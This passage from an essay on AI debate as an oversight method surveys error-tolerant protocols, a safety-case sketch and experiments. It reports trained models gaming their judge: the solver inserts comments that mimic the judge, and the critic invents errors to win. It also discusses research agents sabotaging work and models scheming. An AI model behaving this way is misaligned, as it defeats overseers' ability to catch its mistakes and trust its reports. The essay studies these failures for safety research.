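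Wei Dai also doubted that important claims could survive Bob's objections. He replaced the human judge with an imaginary oracle that can always determine whether a computer program will eventually stop. No ordinary program can do this in every case. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program stops, and *μ* gives all programs equal weight. The programs relevant to that one make up a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers about all of them. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

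Irving's reply dealt only with how to set *ε*. Wei Dai's example depends on Bob choosing his set after he has seen the question. Bob does this in Irving's protocol because the software copies him at that point. Making him choose beforehand would stop him from using his whole allowance on one subject. In principle he could still correct all of the judge's errors, since they are the same whatever the debate is about. But he would have to find them all in advance, which is even harder than Cliff's task.

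### Arguments that tolerate mistakes

More recent theory partly answers Wei Dai's question about which claims could survive. In a protocol by Li and colleagues, Alice divides her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. Bob can either choose one to debate further or win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the relevant papers support her, when in fact no more than half do. Then at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of the ones she cites, don't support her. If Bob picks one of the cited papers at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one that doesn't. If she cites only 50 papers out of 99, a single wrong citation would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Bob can object to an argument that depends on such a narrow majority even if he finds no error in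 it.

In a debate with three such rounds, Bob's chance of ending at a false claim is at least (1/4)³, or 1/64. Over about 190 debates, he has a 95% chance of reaching a false claim at least once. If each claim had 99 parts, checking every part would mean judging 970,299 final claims.

Bob can do this whatever strategy Alice uses, and the guarantee applies to each question separately. Prover-estimator debate has neither property. Li and colleagues also prove that, for arguments with a given sensitivity, no protocol that treats human judgement purely as an oracle can do substantially better than theirs. A substantially better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people judge.

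Their guarantee still assumes that the verdict on the final claim is right, and small errors matter a great deal when Bob has only a 1/64 chance of catching a lie. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims. An honest Alice should win all 190 debates, but she now has an 85% chance of losing at least one. The designer would have to judge her honesty by how often she loses, which is about 1% of the time if she is honest and 2.5% if she is lying. Telling these rates apart reliably takes roughly 750 debates, and it becomes harder if Bob learns which true claims the judge tends to reject.

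Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, also rely on arguments that tolerate errors. They point out that debate assumes two equally capable AI systems, one of which tells the truth. Their protocols instead use a single AI, which reports the result of a computation that used many human judgements. They call the computation *ε*-robust if changing up to a fraction *ε* of those judgements never changes the result.

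If *ε* is 5%, an AI can change the result only by misreporting more than 5% of the judgements. A designer who picks 59 judgements at random and asks the people concerned has a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. The full protocols also make the AI prove that it asked the right questions.

These checks test whether the AI reported people's answers accurately, but not whether the people were right. Human mistakes also use up some of the margin for error. If people are wrong about 3% of the judgements, the AI may exceed it by misreporting only slightly more than 2%, so the designer would need about 149 checks instead of 59.

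Chen and colleagues think it is natural to require robustness when people supply the answers, because a result that depends on every answer being right doesn't mean much. They suggest making results robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. But voting doesn't correct mistakes that everyone shares, and some conclusions depend on a single fact that redundancy can't replace.

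### When training finds the judge's mistakes

A judge's errors become more dangerous once an AI system trains on her verdicts. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such training concentrates the system's errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

Suppose a model makes 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training removes those 74, 8 obvious and 18 subtle mistakes remain. When the model makes them again, she will catch only about 9 of the 26. The model has improved, but the reviewer's detection rate has fallen from 74% to 35% even though she is as careful as before. This assumes that the model only stops making the mistakes she catches. It may also learn to make new ones that she misses.

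Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate can resist this pressure. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and kept the judge, the smaller Flash Lite, unchanged throughout. The judge could solve about 67% of the mathematics problems itself. The researchers had the right answers but hid them from the judge. They compared debate with training in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with training in which an answer key replaced the judge.

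| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only her solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain in accuracy was only two percentage points, but the results after the peak were more striking. Without Bob, the judge approved more and more of Alice's solutions while fewer of them were right. With Bob, accuracy levelled off near its highest point. This matters because a designer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

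The researchers also measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who does no better than chance. The correlation fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him. When Alice argued alone, she learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice didn't develop these habits when she faced Bob, though she still took shortcuts.

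Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward came from making Alice lose, so he learned to attack almost everything. Some of his objections identified steps she had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob often invented errors, and he easily swayed the judge.

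In their account of the work, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence attorney and accept that he may lie. Users will see only Alice's first answer, so the important question is whether his attacks improve that answer. But if a false attack persuades the judge, Alice loses her reward for being right.

The researchers expect such judge hacking unless designers restrict the players. In the early runs without a word limit, it made accuracy collapse. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

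Other remedies did no better than training Alice alone. The researchers tried showing the judge two solutions at once, having Alice number her steps, allowing draws, and using a critic that didn't learn. They also used the answer key to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether or not Alice was correct. He improved slowly, but he did learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that alone, so the difficulty seems to have been persuading this judge of the truth.

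Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which judge hacking got worse during debate training, although Alice's accuracy improved. They note that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve, and they think this is why its reasoning was limited. It isn't clear whether these differences explain the opposite results, so the favourable result may depend on the particular judge and a carefully chosen word limit. Both experiments used mathematics, where the judge can check an argument more easily than in most subjects.

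### Persuading human judges

Human judges are also too easily swayed by how much is said. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a person or an AI that argued for it.

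The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who voted on which policies to argue for and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated subject did. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

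The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This coaching didn't significantly improve their results. But the AI normally replied almost immediately and wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters before coaching. When it had to write messages as short as the debaters' and take as long to write them, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

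The limits reduced the number of factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' impressions of whether their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

In a debate, an opponent could point out false claims, but nobody did so in these experiments. They also measured changes of opinion on policy questions, so they don't show whether people ended up closer to the truth. They are better evidence about the risks of consultancy than about the risks of debate. Still, an opponent with the same word limit would have trouble answering 37 claims, because rebutting a false claim often takes longer than making one.

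Word limits don't make an AI harmless either. The restricted AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points. A designer who limits words might therefore also limit the number of factual claims, so that the opponent has room to answer each one.

Most of the persuasion was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This helps little in training, because the debater receives its reward as soon as the judge gives her verdict. But it suggests having judges reconsider a sample of verdicts later, to find those that depended on the immediate effect of the conversation.

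### Which part of a safety case fails

A safety case is the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer would have to show to rely on debate. Its example is a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre that has no outside connection and that the company resets after each run. The main danger is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

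The developer has to defend four claims.

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with *M*, an enormous procedure in which judges would consider every possible argument. They have to show first that debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*, and then that *M*'s answers are mostly true. Systematic errors by judges undermine the second claim, so the people judging *M*'s arguments must make few of them, and an AI model that imitates those people must do so accurately. Random errors matter less because they should average out over training.

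Once the second claim fails, the others offer little protection. An agent that plays the game very well will be very good at exploiting the judges' mistakes. Further training won't correct those mistakes, because the rewards come from the same kind of verdict. The fourth claim relies on an error rate that is now wrong. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and needs 50 bad ones to sabotage the research. At an error rate of 0.1%, about 10 of its actions will be bad. If judges' mistakes raise the rate to 1%, about 100 will be.

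Buhl and colleagues count errors this way because the agent might behave badly only where the judges can't tell. They assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it could, since the developer doesn't know where those places are.

They suggest testing judges in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, and looking for known biases on questions without an answer key. They concede that results from mathematics may not carry over, that people may have biases nobody knows about, and that it isn't clear how low the error rate has to be. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. Like Irving's rule, one of their proposals would let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

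*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases for AI alignment have departed from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers mostly use one to justify a system after developing it. Under the older approach, the developer would treat judge error as a hazard from the start and keep measuring it after deploying the agent.

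### When experts disagree or share a mistake

Under the ε assumption, every question has a right answer that the judge either gives or misses. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this doesn't describe some of the most important questions in AI safety research well. For example, researchers may deliberately train a small model to deceive people and then study how to detect it. Experts may disagree about how much the results reveal about whether a much larger model is deceptive, even when they know exactly what happened in the experiment.

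Dividing a hard question into smaller ones can leave several that experts would answer differently. If six experts out of ten would say yes and four no, the verdict depends partly on who happens to be judging. A jury can record the split but can't show that the six are right. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing the question is still useful if people judge each part more accurately than the whole, but say nobody yet knows how often this is true in alignment research.

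Judges can also be right about every piece of evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from all of it. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI models behave, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers.

Suppose a developer starts with a credence of 0.5 that the model is scheming, and that each paper's result was half as likely if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that all ten papers would then have come out favourably whether or not the model was scheming. The probability of ten favourable results from a scheming model is

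0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that the model is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. That is more than ninety times as high, although every paper reported its own results correctly.

Bob's allowance offers little protection against this. If he can change 5% of the answers, he can't remove even one of ten papers, but a false assumption would undermine all ten. The debaters would have to argue about the assumption, and the judge would have to decide how much of the evidence depends on it. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods, including debate, don't handle this kind of judgement satisfactorily. They suggest testing new methods on questions that specialists can answer and laypeople can't, or on finished research projects whose results the AI hasn't seen.
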